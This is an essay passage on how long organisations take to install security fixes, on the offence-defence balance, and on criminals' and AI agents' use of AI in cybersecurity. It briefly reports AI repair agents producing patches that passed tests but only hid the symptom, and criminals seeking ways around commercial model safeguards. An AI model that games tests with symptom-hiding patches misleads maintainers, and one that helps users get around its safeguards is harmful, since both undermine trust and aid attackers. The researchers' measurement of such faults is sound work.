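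## How long do organisations take to install fixes and adopt AI security tools?

When curl's maintainers release a fix, everyone who runs curl still has to install it. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track whether they do, but some firms that scan networks for known flaws do track this. They mostly cover "exploited flaws", meaning those that CISA, the American cyber security agency, has catalogued as used by attackers.

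The best-known figures come from Verizon's annual breach report, which put the median time to fully patch an exploited flaw at 43 days in the year to October 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations it covered had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median therefore presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed, and would be longer if it included the rest.

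Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) points out that Claude Mythos and similar models can't have caused this slowdown, because the data end before their release. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws. SecurityWeek reported that the median organisation had 50% more exploited flaws to patch than a year earlier. So the flaws that AI models found in 2026 reached organisations that were already falling behind on patching.

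### A patch arrives at a hospital

Suppose a supplier releases a fix for the software that stores a hospital's X-rays and scans. The hospital first has to know which machines run that software. The main server is easy to identify, but copies that came inside a scanner or that a research group installed for itself are harder to find. The complementary investment is an up-to-date inventory that lists each machine's software and the person responsible for the machine. Only 29% of British businesses, and 70% of large ones, have even a list of their critical assets, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

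Staff then have to check whether the fix breaks anything. The server exchanges data with scanners, patient records and doctors' screens, and a fix that breaks one of these connections could leave a surgeon without a scan. To test the fix safely, the hospital needs a second copy of the system and automated tests. Without them, it can install the fix on one unimportant machine and wait for complaints, but that takes days and may miss a fault in an important connection.

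Someone also has to agree to interrupt the service. The security team usually can't order the radiology department to stop work, and the head of radiology gets no credit for preventing an attack. The investment needed here is an agreement, made before any emergency, on who can order a shutdown and how serious a flaw must be to justify one. This agreement costs almost nothing, but it may be the hardest of the investments to make.

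Restarting a server to install a fix might take ten minutes, but a hospital without a spare server may have to wait for a maintenance window, such as a Sunday night. If it has paid for a spare, it can move the work there and patch the main server at noon. A power company with a flaw in its control system could wait much longer, until the plant's next planned shutdown.

Finally, somebody has to check that the fix is running. Some installations fail, some laptops are off that day, and restoring a machine from a backup made before the fix brings the flaw back. The hospital needs a scanner that can reach every machine, and staff with time to follow up on those without the fix.

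Some of these steps can overlap, since staff can ask for a window while they are still testing. But the hospital can't do much about a machine it doesn't know it has, so a poor inventory can undermine good work at every later step. Old equipment may also prevent the process from starting. One large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines relied on software too old to meet Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security.

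Hospitals are probably among the slower organisations to install fixes. Organisations in healthcare, education and public finance often patch more slowly than those in technology and telecommunications, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*, which reports on research by Moody's.

Small organisations can avoid some of the investment by hiring an outside security provider. About 64% of small British businesses and 70% of medium ones do so, compared with 42% of large ones. A medium-sized construction company told DSIT that its provider had begun to search for vulnerabilities and fix them. A provider can build one inventory system and one set of tests and use them for hundreds of clients, but it still needs each client's permission to restart systems.

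### Why one source reports 9 days and another 87

Published patching times differ by a factor of nearly ten, mostly because they measure different things. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by Qualys, draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Qualys sells software for finding and fixing flaws. It also supplied data to Verizon, so the two companies' results aren't independent. Moody's reported 87 days in October 2026 and, earlier, about 59 days for top-priority flaws, a figure that appears in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

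| Source | What it measured | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys | One flaw on one machine, from detection to fix, leaving out machines without a fix | 9 days |
| Verizon | A full fix of an exploited flaw | 43 days |
| Moody's, earlier figure | Top-priority exploited flaws | 59 days |
| Moody's, October 2026 | Exploited flaws | 87 days |

If a hospital has 100 vulnerable machines and fixes the fiftieth on day 9 and the hundredth on day 43, its median fix time is about 9 days, but an attacker who needs only one way in has 43 days to find an unfixed machine. Qualys also leaves the worst cases out of its median. Counting every machine, it found that 35% still had the flaw 28 days after CISA listed it, and 9% still had it after a year.

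The average can be much longer than the median for the same reason. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a widely used programming framework, the average was 266 days, more than five times the median. Qualys attributes such long tails to forgotten servers, remote laptops and work that teams put off. It says some fixes never arrive because of unclear ownership, old systems and restricted maintenance windows. These explanations match the hospital's problems quite well, but Qualys hasn't measured how much each factor contributes.

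Moody's looked at flaws visible from outside an organisation's network, which ought to be the first ones it fixes. Even so, 60% of the organisations had at least one exploited flaw of this kind in 2025, and in any given month nearly 40% had one more than 45 days old.

In DSIT's survey of 2,112 businesses, only 34% had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, though the figure was 56% for medium businesses and 73% for large ones. The overall figure was 32% in the previous edition, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) noted, and DSIT doesn't list the change among its significant ones. Businesses that have a policy may not always follow it. Few very small firms have anyone in an IT role looking after security, so some respondents may not have known how quickly their firm installed updates.

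### What would faster discovery save?

The delay between starting to search for a flaw and protecting a machine from it is the sum of its stages. Suppose it takes 30 days to find the flaw, 10 to triage it and 20 to write and release a fix. For installation, we can try both Verizon's figure of 43 days and Moody's of 87, although neither is necessarily measured from the day the fix comes out.

| | Total if installation takes 43 days | Total if installation takes 87 days |
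|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 103 | 147 |
| Discovery falls from 30 days to 1 | 74 | 118 |
| Installation time halves | 81.5 | 103.5 |
| Both | 52.5 | 74.5 |

A better model saves more time than halving installation time does if we use Verizon's figure, but less if we use Moody's. The two save the same amount of time when installation takes 58 days, which is well within the range of published estimates. So the sum of the stages doesn't by itself support the claim that integration is the limit, at least for an organisation that still takes a month to find its flaws.

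Faster discovery can greatly shorten the total time only once. When a search takes a day, a model ten times faster saves less than another day, while installation still takes six weeks or three months. Xint's search of Linux code already took only an hour, so a faster model would save even less.

The total also wrongly treats every day as equally dangerous. If attackers don't know about the flaw, the 30 days of searching do no harm, and the danger may begin only when the fix comes out and reveals the flaw. In that case, faster discovery doesn't shorten the exposure window, while halving installation time cuts it by 21.5 or 43.5 days. If attackers found the flaw first, every day of the search counts and the table's totals are correct. The value of faster discovery therefore depends heavily on how often attackers find flaws first.

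### When faster discovery makes everyone wait

The example above follows one flaw. Real organisations receive many, and they have to share the same staff.

If the hospital's team can install ten patches a week and suppliers release eight, no patch waits long. If AI tools then raise releases to 14 a week, the backlog grows by four a week. After ten weeks, 40 patches are waiting, and a new one waits four weeks for its turn. Those 28 days cancel almost all of the 29 days that faster discovery saved. After six months, the wait is more than ten weeks, and the average flaw stays on the hospital's machines longer than it did before the models improved.

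The surge may not last, since a program contains a limited number of old flaws. If releases fall back to eight a week after those first ten weeks, the team's backlog shrinks by two patches a week and takes another 20 weeks to clear.

A team can avoid much of this harm if it knows which patches matter. If two of the 14 are urgent and it installs those first, they don't have to wait. But if a model marks 12 of the 14 as critical, the urgent queue grows by two a week, and the hospital's urgent patches have to wait again. Claude's habit of overrating severity could therefore do serious damage later in the process, even when the flaws are real.

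Backlogs have already overwhelmed some of the people who check bug reports, a step that comes before fixes are installed. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, gives curl and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty as examples of programmes that had to close because they received more submissions than they could check.

It is less clear that installation works like a queue. Verizon's figures fit the idea, because the number of exploited flaws rose by half and patching took about a third longer. Qualys makes the same argument with its own data. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of exploited flaws on customers' machines rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, counting each flaw once for every machine that had it. The share that remained after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%.

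However, the results would have been far worse if teams could install only a fixed number of patches. The number fixed within 28 days rose from 216 million to 343 million, or 59%. The number fixed within a week has risen more than sixfold since 2022. Some of that growth came from broader coverage of organisations, but much of it probably came from the way patching works. Once a team has tested a fix and obtained permission to install it, it can often send it to ten thousand machines almost as easily as to ten. Suppliers also bundle many fixes into one update, which needs only one restart.

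The share of flaws that organisations fix within a week of detection has hardly changed. In each of the four years, 58 to 63% remained unfixed after seven days. Verizon, as quoted by the security company runZero, suggested that this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching. Because the share stayed the same while the workload grew nearly eightfold, I think fixed patching schedules are a more likely explanation than a shortage of staff.

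If the hospital patches on the last Sunday of the month, a spare server or an agreement with radiology to allow weekly restarts would let it patch sooner, but hiring two more engineers would not.

Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes more strongly that gradual investment in staff, tools or process cannot close the gap and that only automated repair can. Qualys sells automated repair, and its own data give some reason to doubt this claim. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of exploited flaws on customers' machines more than doubled, yet the share still open after 28 days fell from 35% to 27%. Ordinary improvements evidently worked that year, and one bad year afterwards doesn't show that they have stopped working for good.

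Some organisations also install fixes much faster than others. In 2025, teams fixed 12% of exploited flaws before CISA listed them. These teams had the same public information as everyone else, but guessed from other signs which flaws attackers would use.

### Some of the delay is sensible

A patch can cause an outage. Suppose that installing the hospital's patch untested has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £200,000, and that two weeks of testing cuts the chance to 0.1%. Testing then saves £1,800 on average. If a break-in would cost £2 million, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in through this flaw during those two weeks is below 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

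For most flaws, a hospital is surely better off waiting a fortnight to install the patch. Google's figure of one exploited flaw in 431 covers the whole world, so the chance that attackers use a particular flaw against a particular hospital in a given fortnight is tiny. For an exploited flaw on an internet-facing server, the chance might be 1%. Waiting would then save £1,800 but carry an expected loss of £20,000, so the hospital should install the patch straight away.

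So we would expect sensible organisations to install most patches slowly and a few quickly. All the patching times above are for exploited flaws, where waiting is hardest to justify, and careful testing seems unlikely to account for most of the 43 or 87 days. Moody's results for flaws visible from outside suggest the same.

Organisations can still have good reasons to leave some exploited flaws unpatched. The vulnerable machine may be disconnected from the internet, or another control may already block the attack, but scanners may still count the machine as unpatched. Qualys says that when it tests highly exploitable flaws, only a fraction pose a real risk once existing protections are taken into account. Qualys also sells that kind of testing, but the basic point is reasonable, and it means patching statistics somewhat exaggerate how exposed organisations are.

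Security teams also have other threats to deal with. In Verizon's report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceptive phone call. A team that puts all other work aside to patch might neglect a bigger danger.

Murphy and Stone divide companies into leading-edge organisations, which can and do invest in security, and trailing-edge organisations, which spend little, run old systems and struggle to install patches quickly. Trailing-edge organisations may underspend because it seems rational to bet that nobody will bother to attack them. Their own experience may encourage that bet. In DSIT's survey, among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. But a survey of this size will miss most of the rare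 disasters, which probably account for much of the expected loss.

Waiting can make sense for an organisation and still harm others. Suppose a break-in at the hospital would cost its patients another £10 million. If the hospital counted their losses as well as its own, it should stop waiting when the chance of a break-in reached about one in 6,700, rather than one in 1,100. Companies are rarely liable for such costs, as Murphy and Stone point out, and neither a better model nor a better inventory would change that.

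### AI in the security team

Besides finding and fixing flaws, security teams investigate alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless, and deal with attackers who have already got in. A general model can help by summarising what happened, explaining a suspicious script or suggesting what to do next. Microsoft sells such an assistant, Security Copilot, and its researchers have produced some of the few studies of what these tools do for security teams.

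In the most relevant study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), James Bono and colleagues used records from organisations' live operations and found that adopting generative AI was associated with a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve a security incident. They acknowledge that they can't say the tool caused the fall, because there were differences they couldn't observe.

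The organisations that chose to adopt may have been making other improvements at the same time, as may the firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's work on computers. Average resolution time can also fall for bad reasons, such as analysts closing incidents too early. Microsoft has an obvious interest in a favourable result.

Microsoft has also run randomised trials, which deal with the selection problem. Participants with the assistant were faster and more accurate at tasks such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. But because these were set tasks done by individuals in a test environment, the trials can't show whether a whole security team becomes quicker when it spends half its time waiting for another department to reply.

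If the 30% figure is even half right, alert handling may be one of the easier places to use AI, because the analyst still receives an alert, investigates it and closes it. Banks likewise improved their fraud checks without changing their workflow. The hospital could benefit without settling who may shut down radiology. Quicker responses would limit the damage from flaws it hasn't yet patched, but wouldn't get the patches installed any sooner.

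We know less about how many security teams use AI tools. DSIT's interviewers found only that the use of AI in cyber security varied greatly between organisations. DSIT has more precise figures for AI of any kind. By late 2025, 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, and the share was higher among medium businesses (39%) and large ones (45%). Another 10% were adopting AI or actively considering it, while 45% thought it wasn't relevant to them. The American factory survey found a similar rate of adoption in 2021, but for older kinds of AI, so the two can't show a trend.

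The share of businesses using AI for defence could be well below the 21% counted as AI adopters, since a business counts if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. It could also be higher than managers realise, because nearly half of British businesses buy security from an outside provider. If the provider starts using AI to sort alerts, its clients benefit without adopting AI themselves.

Organisations that adopt these tools themselves also have to work out how to manage the risks. Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, only 24% had any security practices for managing its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. A tool that can read every alert in a hospital, or restart its servers, needs close supervision, though a chatbot that drafts emails may not.

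## Do attackers face the same delay?

A hospital that takes six weeks to install a fix is safe if attackers need seven to exploit the flaw. Slow defence does harm only when attackers are quicker, so it matters how long attackers take to put new tools to use.

The exposure window runs from the day attackers can use a flaw to the day the fix is installed. Suppose a supplier releases a fix on day 0 and a hospital finishes installing it on day 43, the median Verizon reports for exploited flaws. If a criminal gang needs 30 days to build an attack, the window lasts 13 days. If AI lets the gang build it in two days, the window lasts 41 days, even though the hospital is no slower. To get back to 13 days, the hospital would have to finish by day 15.

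Attackers have sometimes been slow too. Murphy and Stone describe how Apache announced a serious flaw in its Struts software on 6 March 2017. Staff at Equifax, an American credit agency, patched their systems within days but missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers began their attack on 13 May, 68 days after the announcement, and took records on about 148 million people. An organisation that patched every machine in 43 days would have finished more than three weeks before the attack began.

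Some attackers have longer to exploit a flaw than others. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack about two months before the attack began and a month before anyone publicly demonstrated how to exploit it. Companies that patched in that first month were probably never exposed to ordinary criminals. But the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years, so it had far longer to exploit it.

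Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found some attackers scanning for vulnerable machines within 15 minutes of a flaw's announcement, according to IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities*. Scanning only identifies possible targets, and some of these attackers may not yet have had a way to use the flaw.

### Why neglected targets could become worth attacking

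Murphy and Stone think the usual debate over whether AI favours attackers or defenders matters mainly to leading-edge organisations such as Google, which can respond when attackers spend more. They argue that trailing-edge organisations have mostly been right to bet that attackers would ignore them, because a shortage of skilled labour has kept the number of attacks down, but that AI will relieve the shortage. Attackers will then reach companies they used to ignore, and those companies will need months or years to catch up.

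The claim about labour is an inference. Far more companies have weak security than suffer serious attacks, so something other than a lack of targets must be limiting attackers. Murphy and Stone cite a study of the ransomware gang Conti, which advertised jobs that required considerable training. They also cite a study which found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. These findings suggest that skilled people were scarce, but they don't show how many more attacks there would be if there were more of them. Fear of arrest also deters attackers, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge, and many small companies may have little worth stealing.

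If labour is what limits attacks, a fall in its cost could make many more of them profitable. Suppose an attack on a small company brings in £3,000 on average but takes £5,000 of skilled work, so criminals have no financial reason to attempt it. If AI cuts the cost of the work to £500, thousands of similar companies become worth attacking at once, even though their security has not got worse.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of attacks by running parts of them without supervision and by helping people with little training. They had some evidence for this in 2025. Models sometimes broke into vulnerable systems without help in benchmark tests, and one of the two researchers used a general-purpose model to build working attacks on several serious flaws within hours. They also expect AI to make attackers harder to trace, which would weaken the threat of arrest, but this is a prediction.

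Their argument also assumes that criminals can get help from a capable model, either by finding one without safeguards or by getting around another's. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that they don't examine this assumption. Evidence on what criminals actually do shows that it matters.

On the defenders' side, they expect tools that write and review code to spread fairly easily, because companies use a small number of programming languages. Tools that keep an inventory or watch a network for intruders are harder to adopt, because every company's systems are different and someone has to fit the tool to them. The evidence for this comes mostly from the Equifax case. An AI inventory might well have found the forgotten application. But Equifax had learned from an audit years earlier that it needed an accurate inventory and automated patching, and it hadn't acted on the advice in time, so it might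 not have put a better tool to use in time either.

Equifax is only one case, but the patching times from Verizon and Moody's suggest that many other organizations have had similar delays. Murphy and Stone expect that defenders who can observe their whole network will eventually gain a decisive advantage at spotting intruders, so their warning is mainly about the years before that happens.

An unusual network also hinders intruders. Someone who breaks into the hospital's network has to work out where the valuable records are and which accounts can reach them. But the intruder needs only one route to the records, while the hospital has to monitor every route.

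### When both sides search harder

Better models help both attackers and defenders look for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and so shift the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage between the two sides. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that this term has several meanings, including how much each side must spend and how much damage attacks do.

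Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked a narrower question: if both sides put more effort into finding flaws, how many will attackers know about that defenders don't? Their simplest model gives the expected number as:

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

$N$ is the total number of flaws in the software, $A$ is the number the attacker's effort would find on average, and $D$ is the number the defender's effort would find. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, each of the attacker's two has an 80% chance of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws.

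The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws. Its last column extends the original model by assuming that the defender finds flaws but gets only half of the fixes installed in time.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender finds as many | Usable if the defender finds none | Usable if the defender finds as many but installs half the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
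| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. But the number of flaws is finite, and once the defender has found most of them, nearly every flaw the attacker finds is one the defender already knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with building a wall along a border, where half a wall gives much less than half the protection because an invader can go round it.

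If the defender doesn't search at all, this turning point never comes, and every improvement in the attacker's tools gives the attacker more flaws to use. The "defender" in the model is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, so a small hospital benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla searches its own code, even if the hospital does no searching itself. The hospital gets no such help with programs that only it uses.

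Nobody else can install the hospital's fixes either. The original model leaves out the need to install fixes, because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In the last column, where half of the fixes aren't running in time, each increase in searching helps the attacker. In the bottom row, the defender has found all ten flaws, but the attacker can still use five. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result therefore applies to an organisation only if it installs fixes fairly reliably and has someone searching for flaws.

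The model also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. If both use similar tools, their discoveries will probably overlap, which helps the defender. There were signs of such overlap in 2026, when Anthropic and Google separately found the same firmware flaw and many of Anthropic's reports to maintainers were duplicates. The model further assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If AI leads people to write much more code, there may be more flaws to find each year.

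We don't know which row of the table describes most software, because nobody knows how many flaws are left. The curl project may be near the bottom, since Claude Mythos found so few flaws there, and Firefox was probably higher up.

### What a criminal gang has to build

In some ways, attackers can adopt AI much more easily than the hospital can, because they have no patients, maintenance windows or old scanner that must keep running. They can also tolerate more failure, since an attack tool that fails 95 times in 100 still produces five victims, while a patching tool that breaks five servers in 100 is unusable.

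In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) compare criminal gangs to technology start-ups in a harsh market. Legitimate start-ups often find it expensive to adapt AI tools to their needs. Gangs have to do the same work without outside investors and with little reliable information from other gangs, while police and rivals try to put them out of business. They also need servers, customers, partners they can trust, and a way to turn what they steal into money they can spend. Hughes and colleagues consider this dull administrative work a bigger obstacle to growth than coding, because most criminals reuse other people's programs.

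This conflicts with Murphy and Stone's view of what limits attacks. Suppose only £1,500 of the £5,000 cost in the earlier example is technical work, and the other £3,500 is spent on paying partners and moving the money. If AI cuts the cost of the technical work by 90%, the attack still costs £3,650, which is more than the £3,000 it brings in. The gang will leave the small company alone until the other costs fall too.

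Moving the money does seem to be a separate trade. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Of nearly 51,000 accounts, 72% had posted about only one stage of fraud, such as hacking, forging documents or laundering. The bank fraud and laundering communities shared fewer than a third as many members as chance would predict. A hacker who breaks into ten times as many accounts will probably need other people to launder ten times as much money. But one person can run several forum accounts, so these figures may overstate how specialised criminals are.

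Speed carries risks for attackers too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a break-in as a race between getting past defences and getting caught. In this model, a small change in the two sides' relative speed can matter as much as an enormous change in the number of attacks. But intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts, and they would still have that reason to go slowly with a faster tool. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by limiting how much data can leave the network at once or by requiring a person to approve risky actions. The hospital could add some of these limits without first patching every machine.

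### What criminals were using AI for

The best evidence on criminals' uptake of AI comes from their own discussions. Hughes and colleagues collected nearly 98,000 forum threads that touched on AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. They found great interest in AI but few signs that it had changed much. Novices benefited little from coding assistants and mostly kept using ready-made programs. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, often for their legal day jobs. The researchers found no credible accounts of anyone using a model to find a new flaw.

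AI had made the most difference in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even there, people using AI reported doing a lot of manual work. Some also found that AI had damaged their business. Google's AI summaries were drawing visitors away from spam sites, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

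Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026. Forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate companies. Many then complained that their AI-written code was hard to maintain, or that they couldn't make money from the programs they had finished. Factory owners had a similar experience when they fitted an electric motor to their old line shafts. The new technology worked, but the business around it hadn't changed.

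Besides slow integration, poor access to good models may explain part of the delay, and that could end much sooner than a lack of partners or laundering. By late 2024, forum members were struggling to find ways around the safeguards on commercial models that lasted more than a week, and the unrestricted models they could run themselves were slower and much less capable. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, expected abilities like those of Claude Mythos to become widely available. He told IT Brew in April 2026 that attacks of this kind would probably spread within months rather than years. The forum data end only three months later, too soon to show whether he was right.

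Sundriyal and colleagues also found little discussion of AI. In data up to January 2026, AI terms appeared in 0.3% of posts and comments, and in about 1% of those in the hacking community. The communities for defrauding banks and laundering money mentioned AI only eight times in total. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of AI as saturating the communities where criminals share knowledge. But mentions are an unreliable measure of use, because a forger may use an image generator every day without mentioning it, and someone who posts about ChatGPT may never have used it for a crime.

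Victims report more use of AI than appears in criminals' discussions. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. Total reported losses from cyber-enabled crime in the United States were $16.6 billion the year before, so AI cases probably made up a small share. Victims can't always tell whether AI was involved, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

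Open forums also miss the attackers who matter most to a large company or a hospital network. Hughes and colleagues say that their data don't cover closed groups or the more serious attackers. They argue that if AI had transformed those groups' work, AI-based tools and services would already be on sale in the open forums, as happened with earlier criminal inventions. That argument is reasonable for techniques that make money when sold, but a gang with a very profitable method might prefer to keep it secret.

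### Attackers who don't need the money

Government hackers avoid several obstacles that hold criminals back. They have salaries, time and legal protection at home, and spies who steal records don't have to launder money. The group that breached Equifax, for example, only needed to copy the data.

Some evidence suggests that such groups use general models. Google reported in 2025 that state-linked groups from China, Iran and North Korea had used Gemini to research possible targets, according to Murphy and Stone. Anthropic has reported that a cyber-espionage group used its coding assistant. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used the model to run common tools on a larger scale and didn't invent anything new. They also cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate. Failures matter less for a spy than for a defender, because a spy who fails against most targets may still get what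 the government wanted from the rest.

Developers see only what happens on their own systems, and they choose which cases to publish. Their reports therefore show that state groups have begun to use AI, but not how widely they use it or how much it helps.

Attackers can also do damage even when they have difficulty getting paid. WannaCry, apparently North Korea's work, locked hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

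The average attacker's slow progress is also limited reassurance for defenders, because one group may learn much faster than the rest. If 100 capable groups each have an independent 5% chance of learning to use AI well in the next year, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. That group can then attack many organisations and may sell its tools to others, who would benefit without doing the integration themselves. A defender that learns to use AI well can share its tools too, but each organisation still has to install its own fixes.

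## Can AI do the integration work itself?

Each organisation has to install its own fixes, but its own staff may not have to do all the work. The comparison with electric motors looks weakest here, because a motor couldn't draw up plans for a single-storey factory or redesign a lathe. An AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by itself) can write a patch, test it, work out which machines need it and translate an old program into a safer language. If AI can supply its own complementary investment, that investment could arrive with the technology, and the decades that factories needed would be a poor guide to how fast AI is put to use.

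Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected early models to take a lot of work to integrate, but later ones to function like a "drop-in remote worker". Companies already know how to take on a new employee, so they would have much less to redesign. He also thought the later models might arrive before companies had finished integrating the early ones, in which case the benefits would come suddenly.

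### Software that repairs software

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semi-final a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

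DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but not every task produced a patch. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could also mean proving that a flaw exists, judging somebody else's bug report or grouping related findings. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single good system should cost less per patched flaw, because the seven teams were working on the same flaws.

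A patch can also pass every test and still be wrong. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and an input that triggered each one. For 53 of the 63 flaws, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, produced patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's functional tests. Two reviewers read the code and found that 20 of those 53 patches did not fix the flaw correctly. The same was true of 26 of 57 patches from the other agent, which was designed for security work.

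Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One patch to an image library left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which could matter a lot in software that displays hospital scans. The AI models for the two agents cost about $340, and checking their patches took two person-weeks, so the human work almost certainly cost more than the AI even in this small experiment.

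The agents ran on a model from February 2025, and current models surely make fewer mistakes. The better finalists already made fewer, and about 84% of the winning team's patches were correct. But even with a stronger model, tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was "robust integration into autonomous systems" rather than technique. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, and another team lost most of its patching score to a bug in the code that submitted its patches. A system that reliably did only the basics would have finished in the top three. I think this is fairly weak support for the electrification precedent, because engineers can fix a crashing tool once for all its users, whereas every hospital has to decide for itself who may restart its servers.

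The finalists then turned to real flaws, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They first had to rework their systems because maintainers wanted readable reports, while the contest had only required data for a scoring program.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The most impressive example of AI doing integration work is probably the rewriting of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes, and similar mistakes are a common source of security flaws. Rust prevents most of them because its compiler rejects the faulty code. Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to translate them, with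 no bug or security fixes in the meantime.

In May 2026, Sumner rewrote Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, as he described that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He first spent about three hours writing a guide with the model to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Agents then traced how long the program needed each piece of data in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner set dozens of agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for errors, seeing only the result and not the translator's reasoning.

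Writing the Rust code took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Much of the remaining time was spent getting the tests to pass. When Sumner saw a recurring mistake in the output, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

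Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. But the new version evidently works, and organisations often put off replacing old systems for years. A factory owner would not have kept line shafts until 1962 if rebuilding for unit drive had taken two weeks.

But several things made Bun unusually easy to rewrite. The old program was a complete specification of the new one, so nobody had to ask users what they needed. Bun's test suite made about a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against either version. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and he didn't need a supplier's or customer's permission to replace it. His employer also provided a model that the public couldn't yet use.

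Mistakes also did little harm. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began using commands that undid one another's work, so Sumner forbade the commands and restarted. If agents interfered with each other like this on a hospital's live servers, doctors could lose access to patients' scans.

The hospital's X-ray software has few of these advantages. The supplier owns the code, the tests may be poor, and there may be no record of what each scanner needs from the server. An AI could write the missing tests by observing how the present system behaves, but it might then preserve that system's faults. Even for Bun, part of the safety benefit is still to come. Sumner had the agents copy its structure closely, which left developers to clean up some code later that Rust's compiler doesn't fully check.

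### What happened when a company doubled its output

Sumner could settle most questions himself, but at larger companies hundreds of people have to work together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

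Developers reached the target in the tenth month. They averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the order went out. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing, and by one estimate it had doubled after nine months of use. Developers chose when to start, so He and colleagues are less sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026, but a different method put the average effect since adoption at only about 14%.

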